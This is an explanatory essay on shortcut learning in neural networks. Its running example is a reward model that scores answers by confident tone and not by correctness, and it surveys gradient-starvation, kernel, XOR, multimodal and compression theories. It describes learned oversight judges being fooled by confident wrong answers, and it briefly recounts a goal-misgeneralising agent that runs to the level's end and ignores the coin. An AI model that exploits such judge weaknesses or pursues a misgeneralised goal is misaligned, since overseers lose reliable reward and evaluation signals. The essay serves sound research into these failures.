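# Do neural networks ignore a harder-to-learn intended signal when an easy proxy is available?

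## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The examples a neural network learns from usually contain more than one pattern that leads to the right output. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network meant to recognise cows can score well by detecting either the animal or the pasture. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcut learning" for cases where a network follows a rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. One of their cases is a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

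The intended signal is the feature that designers want a network to use. A proxy is another feature that predicts the label in training but isn't what the designers mean. Researchers have reported both that networks neglect the intended signal when a proxy is easier to learn and that they don't. Much of the disagreement comes from using the same word for different outcomes on different data.

### A judge of correct answers

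Suppose a company wants its language model to answer questions correctly but has no time to check every answer. It trains a second network, called a reward model, to judge the answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The reward model reads a question with an answer and outputs a score, and training pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. The company then trains the language model, called the policy in this role, to earn high scores. Reward models are one kind of learned oversight signal, meaning a judgement of behaviour that comes from a trained model. Classifiers that flag harmful text are another.

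The trouble is that in this company's data, correct answers usually also sound confident.

A feature is a property of the input that takes a value on each example. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) calls a feature relevant to a classification task if it takes exactly as many distinct values as there are classes. In the paper's coloured-digit images, the colour feature is 0 for red and 1 for green, and the digit feature is 0 for digits below five and 1 for digits five and above. The company's answers also have two features with two values each. Correctness (correct or wrong) is the intended signal, and tone (confident or hesitant) is the proxy.

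The reward model computes its score from the text and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function summarizes the model's mistakes as one number, where lower is better. For a pair of answers, let m be the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. The usual logistic loss is log(1 + e^−m), which is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the loss depends only on m and not on whether an answer is correct, a change to the weights that raises the scores of good answers through their tone lowers the loss exactly as much as one that raises them equally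 through their content.

### The two-by-two grid

Crossing the two features gives four kinds of answer. To keep the counting simple, let the judge label single answers good or bad.

| | Confident tone | Hesitant tone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Good under either rule | Good by correctness, bad by tone |
| Wrong answer | Bad by correctness, good by tone | Bad under either rule |

If every correct answer in the training data is confident and every wrong one is hesitant, a judge that follows tone will label the examples just as accurately as one that follows correctness. More data of the same sort can't distinguish these two judges, and a test set from the same source, which is how developers ordinarily check a model, can't either. Geirhos and colleagues built a small version of this situation with pictures of stars and moons, in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom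 left and moons in the other two corners. A simple network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. The researchers point out that nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule.

The remaining two cells distinguish the rules, because the rules give different labels to a confident wrong answer and to a hesitant correct one. A training example from either cell is a counterexample if its label follows the intended signal.

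Real data tend to contain a few counterexamples. Suppose tone and correctness agree in 990 of 1,000 answers and conflict in the other 10. The tone judge labels the 990 correctly and scores 99%, but it fails all ten counterexamples, which are the cases where a judge of correctness is worth having. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, similarly describe a pure proxy-follower as scoring 100% on the agreeing group and 0% on the conflicting one. A judge that recognises correctness 97% of the time, whatever the tone, will get nine or ten of the counterexamples right but score only 97% overall, so a developer who picks by overall accuracy will pick the tone judge. On a test with equal numbers of all four combinations of tone and correctness, the tone judge drops to 50% and the other stays at 97%. Even if counterexamples are rare,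 the tone judge's errors matter once a policy trains on its scores, because a confident wrong answer then gets the same score as a confident right one.

Waterbirds is a standard benchmark built on this plan. Its images are photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the network has to name the type of bird. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the number of training images in each group: 3,498 land birds on land, 1,057 water birds on water, 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. The last two groups are the counterexamples, and they make up 5% of the training set.

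*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also tested the reward-model grid directly. It took five reward models, some of them at the top of the public leaderboard, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. Accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried the hedge. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the direct one. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found the same effect in older language models acting as judges, using every combination of tone and correctness. Llama-3-8B picked the right answer 89.4% of the time when the right answer was confident and the wrong one hesitant, and 52.2% when the tones were reversed. GPT-4o scored 94.8% and 90.3%. A judge that used only tone would have scored 100% in the first case and 0% in the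 second, so these models use both tone and correctness, in proportions that vary greatly between models.

The proxy may also differ slightly from the one an outsider would name. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added words of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The model rewarded something closer to the absence of hedging than to a "confident tone", though the latter is convenient shorthand.

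### What "neglect" can mean

A judge may fail on the counterexamples because it contains no usable information about correctness, because it contains such information but that information has little effect on the score, or because its training stopped too early.

To find out whether a network represents a feature, researchers freeze its weights, record one layer's activity on many inputs, and train a small linear classifier to predict the feature from that activity. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) applied this method to image networks trained on data in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When the features were colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than it had been before training. This is neglect in the strongest sense, because training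 removed some, though not all, of the information about a feature that would have solved the task.

Kirichenko and colleagues documented the milder condition, in which the network represents the feature but its output depends on something else. They trained networks on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% on images where the halves conflicted. A linear classifier could still identify the bottom half from the final features with high accuracy when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn. On a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples, a network scored only 38.4% in its worst cell, but about 94% once the experimenters replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. That network had been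 pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, so it may have learned some bird features before seeing the confounded data.

A network can learn the harder feature late. On the coloured digits of Li and colleagues, the network picks up colour almost at once, and the digit becomes dominant only later. Longer training does not always help. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove, for one small network, that if counterexamples are rare enough, the network learns the easy feature first and this then suppresses the harder one, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the harder feature alone. Where counterexamples keep a fixed share of the data, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns both. Partway through training, a test on the conflicting cells may not distinguish a feature the network will learn later from one it will never learn.

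These cases call for different remedies. If the network learns the feature late, more training may be enough. If the feature is present but unused, refitting the last layer on a small balanced set can be enough, as Kirichenko and colleagues propose. If the feature is absent from the representation, refitting the last layer can't recover it.

### Predictivity and availability

Two quantities describe each feature. The first, predictivity, is how well the feature predicts the label in the training data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) considers a feature z whose sign indicates the class, and defines its predictivity as the probability that the label y equals the sign of z. In the company's 1,000 answers, correctness has a predictivity of 1 and tone has a predictivity of 0.99.

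Availability is how easily a given network can extract and use the feature. For example, a hedge may be more available than correctness, because it appears in a few words near the start of an answer, while judging correctness may require solving the problem. Availability also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons, because it applies the same detectors at every position in an image. Studies of language models use the term extractability instead. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) defines it as how easily one can decode a feature from a model after its general pre-training, before it learns the task in question.

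Hermann and colleagues define availability as whatever makes a model use a feature more than the feature's statistics would justify. Explaining a network's behavior by availability is circular if the only evidence of availability is that the network used the feature, so availability must be measured separately. One way is to test how well the feature can be decoded from the pre-trained model or from an untrained network. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, decoding from an untrained network predicted which of two equally predictive features would dominate after training. Experiments that set availability and predictivity independently have found that high availability can outweigh lower predictivity.

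### Three kinds of data

On fully confounded data, the proxy and the intended signal always agree, and both have predictivity 1. If a network learns tone from such data, nothing in the data can show that this is a mistake. The network learns tone entirely because it is the more available signal, so it is a little misleading to call the result neglect.

Where the proxy is less predictive than the intended signal, following it leads to avoidable errors, which for the tone judge number ten in every thousand. Whether ten are enough to change what a network learns is an empirical question. Some reliance on a proxy can be right. If the judge can verify answers with only 90% reliability, while tone matches the label 99% of the time, the best possible predictor for that data relies heavily on tone. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with an optimal classifier and count only reliance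 beyond the optimal classifier's as bias. Definitions in this literature do not all cover the same cases. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information the core feature lacks in training, but not in deployment. Tone in the fully confounded grid would not qualify under that definition, since it adds nothing once correctness is known.

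In the remaining kind of data, the label depends on both features. One example is Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking of answers, from best to worst: correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and direct. Hedging should lower the rank of a correct answer and raise the rank of a wrong one, so a judge needs both tone and correctness. Of the six possible pairs, a judge that uses only tone orders two correctly, reverses two and ties on two. If ties are broken at random, it gets half the pairs right on average, the same as chance. A judge that uses only correctness averages five of six. Reliance on one feature therefore lowers ordinary accuracy and can be detected without a special test set. Data that combine sound and images often have this form.

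### When the labels themselves favour the proxy

So far every label has followed correctness, but annotators can miss mistakes in confident answers. Suppose they label eight of the ten counterexamples by tone. The tone judge now agrees with 998 labels out of 1,000 and the correctness judge with 992. A perfect learner would choose tone, and collecting ten times as many labels from the same annotators would only confirm the choice. This is label bias. In learner bias, the labels follow the intended signal and the network picks up the proxy anyway. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists them as separate problems: reward models can generalise wrongly "even from correctly-labeled training data", and confident wrong answers can mislead annotators.

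Evidence for label bias is fairly direct. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer in assertive and cautious styles, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful annotation. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in both styles, but missed more in assertive text. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, although Hosking and colleagues say they cannot tell which causes which. The effect may vanish when annotators can see the right answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, people who graded answers against a reference were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, with only 100 answers per condition.

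AI safety researchers make a similar distinction about the goals of trained agents. They call it misspecification when the objective itself is wrong. When the objective is right but the system learns a different goal that fitted the training situations, they call it goal misgeneralisation, following Shah, Varma and colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had usually been. Both faults can occur in one system.

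The two causes are hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour alone. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) observes that the chosen and rejected answers in typical preference data differ noticeably in length, tone and correctness. The same difficulty arises with reward models that favour length, and the penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues measured could also have either cause. Separating the two requires checking the counterexamples in the training set against answers known to be right, to see which feature the labels followed.

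## Theory: why the easy feature is learned first, and when the harder one is never learned

Suppose the company has fixed its labels, so that all ten counterexamples among its 1,000 answers are labeled by whether they are correct. How much the judge learns from those ten depends on how much they contribute to each gradient descent step, and that contribution changes a lot during training.

### How a proxy uses up the training signal

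The margin m of an answer is the judge's score for it, with the sign flipped if the answer is labelled bad, so m is positive when the judge's score matches the label. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m), has the derivative −1/(1 + e^m) with respect to m. By the chain rule, the answer's contribution to the gradient includes the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which this section calls the answer's gradient weight.

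An untrained judge that scores every answer zero gives each answer a gradient weight of 0.5. Suppose the judge then learns only tone, until tone alone produces a margin of 5. An answer in which tone and correctness agree now has a gradient weight of 1/(1 + e^5), or about 0.007, while a counterexample has a margin of −5 and a gradient weight of about 0.99. The 990 agreeing answers have a total weight of 6.6 and the ten counterexamples 9.9, so 1% of the data supplies about 60% of the gradient weight. The margin of 5 is illustrative, but the formula holds for any network trained with this loss.

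Learning correctness would raise the margin on all 1,000 answers, so the training signal for it totalled 500 at the start. That signal has now fallen to 16.6, and this thirtyfold loss is called gradient starvation. Most of the remaining signal comes from answers that tone gets wrong, which also push the judge to rely less on tone. The pushes for and against tone balance at a margin of log(99), about 4.6, so a judge that could learn only tone would settle there. With no counterexamples, the margin keeps growing and the signal for correctness shrinks towards zero.

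### The gradient starvation theorems

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, used the term "gradient starvation" for a slightly different case. Every example of one class contains a first feature, only some of them also contain a second, and the other class contains neither, so either feature is enough to identify the class. Training stops once the network reaches a required confidence, and a theorem in the paper limits how confident the network can then be about an input that has only the second feature. If the required confidence is 99.99%, the limit is 72% when the second feature appears in a tenth of the class, and 52%, barely above chance, when it appears in a hundredth.

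The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer, linearly separable data, and neurons that each respond to only one class at the start of training. The neglected feature in this theorem is rarer than the other but no harder to compute, so the theorem better explains why networks neglect rare features than why they neglect difficult ones.

In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a standard network on them. The network scored 100% on test pictures altered in the same way, but 43.2% on unaltered ones. Tachet des Combes and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since brightness is present in every picture and a detail such as whiskers is not. But brightness is also far easier to detect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also can't show whether the network had learned anything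 about the animals, because the researchers measured only its final answers.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, replaced frequency with a more general notion of strength. They consider a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. The gradients of the output on all training examples then form a fixed matrix, which a singular value decomposition splits into orthogonal directions. Each direction is a feature, its singular value s is the feature's strength, and z* is the response of the fully trained network to that feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

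dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0,

in other words, if strengthening feature 1 lowers the final response to feature 2. Their theorem is that this happens in two-class problems with logistic loss and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), provided that feature 1 is the stronger and that the two features overlap slightly in the examples that carry them.

The theorem compares the end points of different training runs. As *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, it doesn't explicitly show gradients diminishing during training. It also shows that the response to feature 2 is lower than it would otherwise be, which is much weaker than showing that it is negligible.

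If large margins cause the problem, one remedy is to keep them small. Pezeshki and colleagues do this by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output, a method they call spectral decoupling. On coloured digits where the link between colour and label reversed at test time, ordinary training scored 23.7% and the penalised network 68.4%, against 73.0% for a network trained only on grey digits. The penalised network had still learned colour. Tested on colours without digits, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, but it was much less confident, so the digit's shape could override the colour when both were present.

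This result is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because colour was the better predictor and a perfect learner would have relied on it too. Deliberate label noise meant that the digit matched the training label in only 75% of images, while colour matched it in 80% or 90%, depending on the batch of data. The researchers also tuned the penalty on the test condition, as they acknowledge. Their experiment with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, does not have the first problem. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. Compared with ordinary training, a variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

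### Why the proxy is ahead to begin with

Starvation requires the network to learn one feature faster than the other. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains this difference in speed with the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one example would change the network's output on another. In an infinitely wide network, this table stays constant during training. It can then be split into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue k. Under squared error, the unlearned part of a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηkt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue is learned in a tenth of the time.

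Lim and colleagues prove that, for a linear network and data that fall into round clusters, directions pointing towards large clusters have large eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, the large clusters are the examples in which proxy and label agree, so the network learns the direction those examples share before it learns anything that would separate out the counterexamples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) has a similar theorem, also in the kernel setting, for the early part of training when the proxy is both frequent and strong.

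Lim and colleagues' second result describes the network after training has converged. Suppose the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, at distance 1 from the origin. The trained network's weight on the direction of a cluster is then π/(V + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and V is the average variance inside clusters. If one cluster has 47.5% of the data and another has 2.5%, their weights are 0.83 and 0.20 when V is 0.1. When V is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96, so the imbalance almost disappears if the clusters are tight. If they are loose, the imbalance remains however long the network trains, because the unequal weights minimise the loss.

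With spectral decoupling, as the penalty on the output grows without limit, the balance between features approaches the one that squared error would produce, which still favours the large clusters. Large margins therefore can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. The researchers found the same preference in a pretrained image network on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the labels implied by the shortcut aligned better with the top of the kernel than the true labels did. But they identified those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the measurement isn't wholly independent of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

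*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the argument to transformers. Near a minimum, the gradient in any direction equals the curvature of the loss in that direction times the remaining error. If the loss curves much more steeply in the directions that encode syntax than in those that encode meaning, syntax dominates the updates. The paper assumes this difference in curvature and checks it empirically. The difference implies only that the model learns meaning much more slowly, not that it never learns it.

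### A signal that no single input reveals

In a linear network, one feature cannot be harder to compute than another in the way that correctness is harder to compute than tone. LaBonte and Muthukumar study the smallest case in which one feature is harder. The intended signal is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, so the label depends on whether they are equal, and neither input alone helps predict it. The proxy is a third input that usually equals the label. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total input is negative.

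The proxy and the XOR feature both start out growing exponentially at similar rates. The proxy gets a larger initial push, by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs, because it correlates directly with the label and the XOR doesn't. In this first phase, the proxy doesn't slow the XOR feature. Once the proxy produces a large margin γ, the growth of the XOR feature is multiplied by e^−γ and practically stops. This is gradient starvation again, and the proof traces it step by step through training. By the end, the network relies almost entirely on the proxy.

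The theorem covers only about as many steps as the network would need to learn the XOR without the proxy, so it leaves open whether the network would eventually learn it. It also requires the share of counterexamples to fall towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 10% counterexamples, the proxy suppressed the XOR throughout the run. With larger shares of counterexamples, some neurons learned the XOR after about 500 steps.

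For a fixed share ε of counterexamples, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified single neuron. The proxy's margin settles at log((1 − ε)/ε), which is the 4.6 from the company's data when ε is 1%. The XOR feature then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2ε(1 − ε) · log((1 − ε)/ε).

If the XOR feature starts at a strength of 0.01, for example, it overtakes the proxy after about 13 units of training time when 10% of the examples are counterexamples, 59 units when 1% are, and 400 when 0.1% are. In this idealised model, it eventually overtakes the proxy at any fixed share of counterexamples, but cutting the share a hundredfold makes this take about thirty times as long. In the full simulations, the network keeps the proxy even after learning the XOR, with different neurons carrying each feature.

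The theory so far concerns plain gradient descent, which learns a feature slowly when its gradient is small. Adam, the optimiser developers normally use for large models, divides each weight's update by a running measure of its gradient's size, which should help the slower feature. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. In the paper's data, a straight boundary on one input separates the two classes fairly well, and using a second input as well would separate them better. Gradient descent produces a network that uses only the first input, while a simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, produces one that uses both.

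The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a simpler loss than the logistic one. But Vasudeva and colleagues also found in experiments that Adam did better than gradient descent on the worst group in four standard benchmarks, including Waterbirds. In a two-dimensional toy problem from Pezeshki and colleagues, however, a network with 500 hidden neurons ignored one dimension as soon as a straight line could separate the classes by a narrow gap, and neither Adam nor longer training changed that. Adam probably weakens the preference for easy features without removing it.

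### Two channels in a linear network

The clearest account of how long the harder feature has to wait comes from networks whose features arrive through separate channels, such as images and sound. Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, study networks with no nonlinearity, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. With one number per channel and two layers, there are two ways to connect the channels x_A and x_B to the output:

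- Late fusion: output = a₂a₁x_A + b₂b₁x_B. Each channel has its own branch, and the branches meet at the end.
- Early fusion: output = w(a x_A + b x_B). The channels meet in the first layer and share the second.

Training minimises squared error and starts from small random weights. In the late-fusion network, the gradient of a₁ is a₂ times the covariance between x_A and the remaining error, and the gradient of a₂ is a₁ times the same covariance. Both weights therefore grow slowly while they are tiny, then exponentially, at a rate set by the channel's covariance with the label. The channel with the larger covariance is learned first.

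The network then comes close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall. Branch A has fitted as much of the label as it can, and b₁ and b₂ are still near zero. The gradient of each b contains the other b as a factor, so both gradients are close to zero too, even though the remaining error may depend entirely on x_B. The loss stays flat until b₁ and b₂ have grown well away from zero, and this plateau is the unimodal phase. Early fusion has no such saddle, because the gradient of b contains the shared weight w as a factor, and w has already grown while the network was learning A. An early-fusion network therefore learns both channels at almost the same time.

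For late fusion, Zhang and colleagues derive the ratio of the two learning times:

t_B / t_A = 1 + (‖Σ_yA‖ − ‖Σ_yB‖) / ‖Σ_yB − Σ_yA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB‖

Here Σ_yA and Σ_yB are the covariances of the label with each channel, Σ_A is the covariance of channel A with itself, and Σ_AB is the covariance between the channels. The numerator is the difference in initial speed. The denominator is the covariance between channel B and the error that remains after A has been fitted. Only this covariance drives learning in B during the plateau.

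An invented example makes the formula easier to read. Let the label equal the intended input x_B, with standard deviation 1, and let the proxy x_A have standard deviation 3 and a correlation of r with x_B. Then Σ_yA = 3r, Σ_yB = 1, Σ_A = 9 and Σ_AB = 3r. The denominator becomes 1 − (3r)(3r)/9 = 1 − r², and the ratio is

t_B / t_A = 1 + (3r − 1)/(1 − r²).

| Correlation r between proxy and intended signal | Time to learn the intended signal, relative to the proxy |
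|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1.7 |
| 0.9 | about 10 |
| 0.99 | about 100 |
| 1 | infinite |

The standard deviation of 3 represents availability, and r represents predictivity. The wait is so long at high correlations mostly because of the denominator. The better the proxy already fits the label, the less error is left for the intended signal to explain. At r = 1 no error is left, so the network never learns x_B.

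The row for r = 0.5 also shows that a network can learn the less useful channel first. The proxy alone can remove r², or 25%, of the squared error, while the intended input alone can remove all of it. The network still learns the proxy first because learning speed depends on covariance, which grows with the scale of the input. Multiplying a channel by 3 adds no information but can make the network learn that channel first. Zhang and colleagues call this preference for the faster but less useful channel "superficial modality preference".

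As long as r is below 1, the delay in this model is temporary. The network gives the proxy a weight of r/3 during the plateau, and that weight falls back to zero once the network has learned the intended input. Scarce data can make the delay permanent. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, each channel has 50 inputs. With 700 training examples, a late-fusion network learns one channel and then the other, and its error on new data falls both times. With 70 examples, the network starts fitting the noise in the first channel during the plateau, so its error on new data rises before it learns the second. Developers usually stop training when that error is lowest, which in this case is just after the network has learned the first channel. If training continues, the network does learn the second channel, but by then it may have overfitted the first so badly that a network with only one channel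 would have done better.

The pattern extends to some nonlinear networks. Zhang and colleagues trained five-layer ReLU networks on pairs of handwritten digits, in which noise corrupted one image more often than the other. Networks that combined the images in the first layer took 1.3 times as long to learn from the noisier image as from the other, and those that combined them in the fifth layer took 6.4 times as long.

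Early fusion can do worse than late fusion when the label is x_A plus the XOR of two inputs in channel B. Zhang and colleagues found that late-fusion ReLU networks always learned this task, but early-fusion networks could fail when x_A had a large variance, because they got stuck in a solution that used only channel A. Sharing neurons helps the second channel if it needs the same kind of processing as the first, and can hurt if it needs its own features. The company's judge resembles an early-fusion network, because tone and content pass through the same layers of a language model. The linear theory would therefore predict little delay, but that prediction may not hold, because judging correctness is surely closer to computing an XOR than a linear function.

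### When the losing channel stays unlearned

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the network still learns the second channel, though late, because the first leaves some error to reduce. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses data in which either channel is enough to classify almost every example. Each of the K classes has its own feature in each channel. On a small fraction μ of examples, a channel's feature is too weak to identify the class, and this fraction can differ between the channels. The network has one hidden layer per channel, adds the results and passes them through fixed output weights. It starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent on the multi-class logistic loss.

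The theorem holds with high probability when K, the number of classes, is sufficiently large. After enough training steps, the network classifies every training example correctly. But with probability p_B, the part of the network that reads channel A fails to learn its features properly, and with probability p_A, the part that reads channel B fails. These probabilities add up to nearly 1, and neither is negligible even if one channel's signal is far stronger. Failing means that this part of the network, tested by itself, gets at least 1/K of new examples wrong. That guaranteed error is only the share of a single class. It is smaller than the paper's description of it as almost random guessing suggests, since guessing at random among K classes would get nearly everything wrong, but it is still larger than the error of a network trained on that channel alone.

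Chance matters this much because of how the neurons behave near zero. Huang and colleagues use an activation function that is a power of its input there, so a neuron's alignment with a feature grows at a rate proportional to its current alignment raised to a power of at least 2. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the cube of the alignment, and one channel's best neuron starts out 10% better aligned than the other's, with everything else equal. By the time the first neuron's alignment has grown without bound, the second's has grown less than 2.5-fold. The first neuron then fits the examples, the loss falls, and the other channel stays near its starting point. This happens separately for each class, so one network can rely on images for some classes and on text for others.

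A corollary gives the jointly trained network's error as approximately p_A μ_A + p_B μ_B, where p is the probability that a channel wins and μ is the fraction of examples on which it is too weak. For example, if the channels are too weak on 2% and 6% of examples and each wins half the time, the joint network has an error of about 4%, compared with 2% for a network trained on only the better channel.

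Both channels carry real information about the label in this setting, so neither is a proxy. The theorem shows that when two features are each nearly sufficient to predict the label, the random starting weights can determine which one the network learns, and further training won't necessarily make it learn the other.

### How many counterexamples make the harder rule worthwhile

The theories so far follow the steps of gradient descent. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ignore the steps and ask which rule gives the shortest description of the training labels. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the inputs. You could first send a rule, which takes L bits, and then use it to encode the N labels, at an average cost of c bits each. A label to which the rule assigns probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so an accurate rule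 makes the labels cheap. The total is

L + N·c.

A proxy has a small L and a larger c. The intended rule has a larger L and a smaller c. With few examples the proxy gives the shorter message, and with many examples the intended rule does. Setting the two totals equal gives the crossover:

N* = (L_intended − L_proxy) / (c_proxy − c_intended),

or the extra description bits divided by the excess bits per label.

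Suppose the intended rule is always right but takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the proxy (a number chosen only for illustration). If the proxy is wrong on a share ε of the labels and assigns probability 1 − ε to each of its predictions, then encoding the labels with the proxy takes an average of ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)) more bits per label than with the intended rule. This quantity is the entropy of the proxy's errors.

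| Share of labels the proxy gets wrong | Excess bits per label | Examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 | about 7,000 | about 350 |
| 1% | 0.081 | about 25,000 | about 250 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 175,000 | about 175 |

From the top row to the bottom, the share of counterexamples falls fiftyfold, but the number the network needs falls only by half. In this account, the count matters much more than the fraction. The number needed falls because a rule that is right 99.9% of the time takes more bits to encode each exception than one that is right 95% of the time. The company's ten counterexamples in 1,000 answers come to about 81 excess bits, which would justify learning correctness only if it took fewer than 81 bits more to describe than tone. If the proxy is never wrong, there are no excess bits, and no amount of data is enough.

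To test this, Marty and colleagues measure L for a neural network by training it on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicts the label. At each stage, they compute how much worse the network predicts the next examples than the finished network would, and L is the sum of these differences. The more examples the network needs to learn a feature, the longer the feature's description. L therefore measures availability without using the network's behavior when both features are present.

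The test used coloured digits, again split at five. In one condition the digit always matched the label and the colour matched it 75% of the time. Small networks relied on colour when the dataset was small and on the digit when it was large. The researchers then varied how well each feature predicted the label and how complex one of them was. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks switched. The networks switched gradually, however, whereas the theory predicts that the learner drops one feature entirely for the other. The result shows that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when it has both, but it doesn't prove that networks compress their data.

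More data can also make a network abandon the digit. In a second condition, random flips meant that the digit matched the label in only 85% of images. Colour was useless by itself, because a given colour went with one class in half of the images and with the other class in the rest. A pattern in the last column of pixels showed which half an image belonged to, so pattern and colour together predicted the label perfectly, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. The networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the patterns at large ones. The same formula gives this upper limit on dataset size, with the memorised patterns as the rule that takes more bits to describe. With noise in 15% of the labels, the digit rule needs 0.61 extra bits per label, so if the patterns took 20,000 extra bits to describe (again an invented number), using them would give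 the shorter total description after about 33,000 examples.

An upper limit of this kind exists whenever some complicated rule predicts the labels better than the intended signal does. Label bias creates this situation, so with enough labels, a judge that started out learning correctness could go on to learn the annotators' mistakes.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations seem to contradict the claim that the number of counterexamples matters more than their fraction. They drew 5,000 new examples at every step, so a 10% share meant 500 counterexamples per step, yet the network still failed to learn the XOR during the run. The results probably differ because the compression account concerns which rule the data justify, while LaBonte and Muthukumar studied which rule gradient descent reaches in a limited number of steps. The fraction controls the speed of learning in their setting, whereas Marty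 and colleagues trained their networks until the loss stopped improving. If so, a developer would need both enough counterexamples in total and enough training for the network to use them.

### Which assumptions fail for large pretrained networks

The most important difference is the starting point. Zhang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and LaBonte and Muthukumar all start from small random weights, and their results depend on which feature first emerges from that random initialization. A pretrained language model used as a judge already represents many features before it is trained on any preference labels. If one of those features separates correct answers from wrong ones, training only has to connect it to the judge's score, and there may be no long plateau. Huang and colleagues suggest that pretraining works well with several channels because it extracts good features from each.

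The compression account can accommodate pretraining more easily, because what the model already knows no longer has to be described. If pretraining cut the gap between correctness and tone from 2,000 bits to 200, the number of counterexamples required would fall from 350 to 35 in the top row of the table. But the formula contains only the difference between the two description lengths, so pretraining would widen the gap if it shortened the description of tone by more than that of correctness.

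The kernel results of Pezeshki and colleagues and of Lim and colleagues have a different weakness, which is that they assume a constant kernel, so the network can only reweight the features it started with. That may be a tolerable description of light fine-tuning on good features, but it can't describe a network that learns to check answers during training. Lim and colleagues' formula for the converged weights assumes a linear network instead of a constant kernel.

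The choice of optimiser also matters, since most of the proofs use plain gradient descent and large models train with Adam. Nearly all the theories consider two cleanly separate features, but a real answer has tone, length, format, vocabulary and correctness, each partly predictive. Marty and colleagues list this as a limitation of their account and expect that a learner faced with many such features would blend several instead of switching from one to another.

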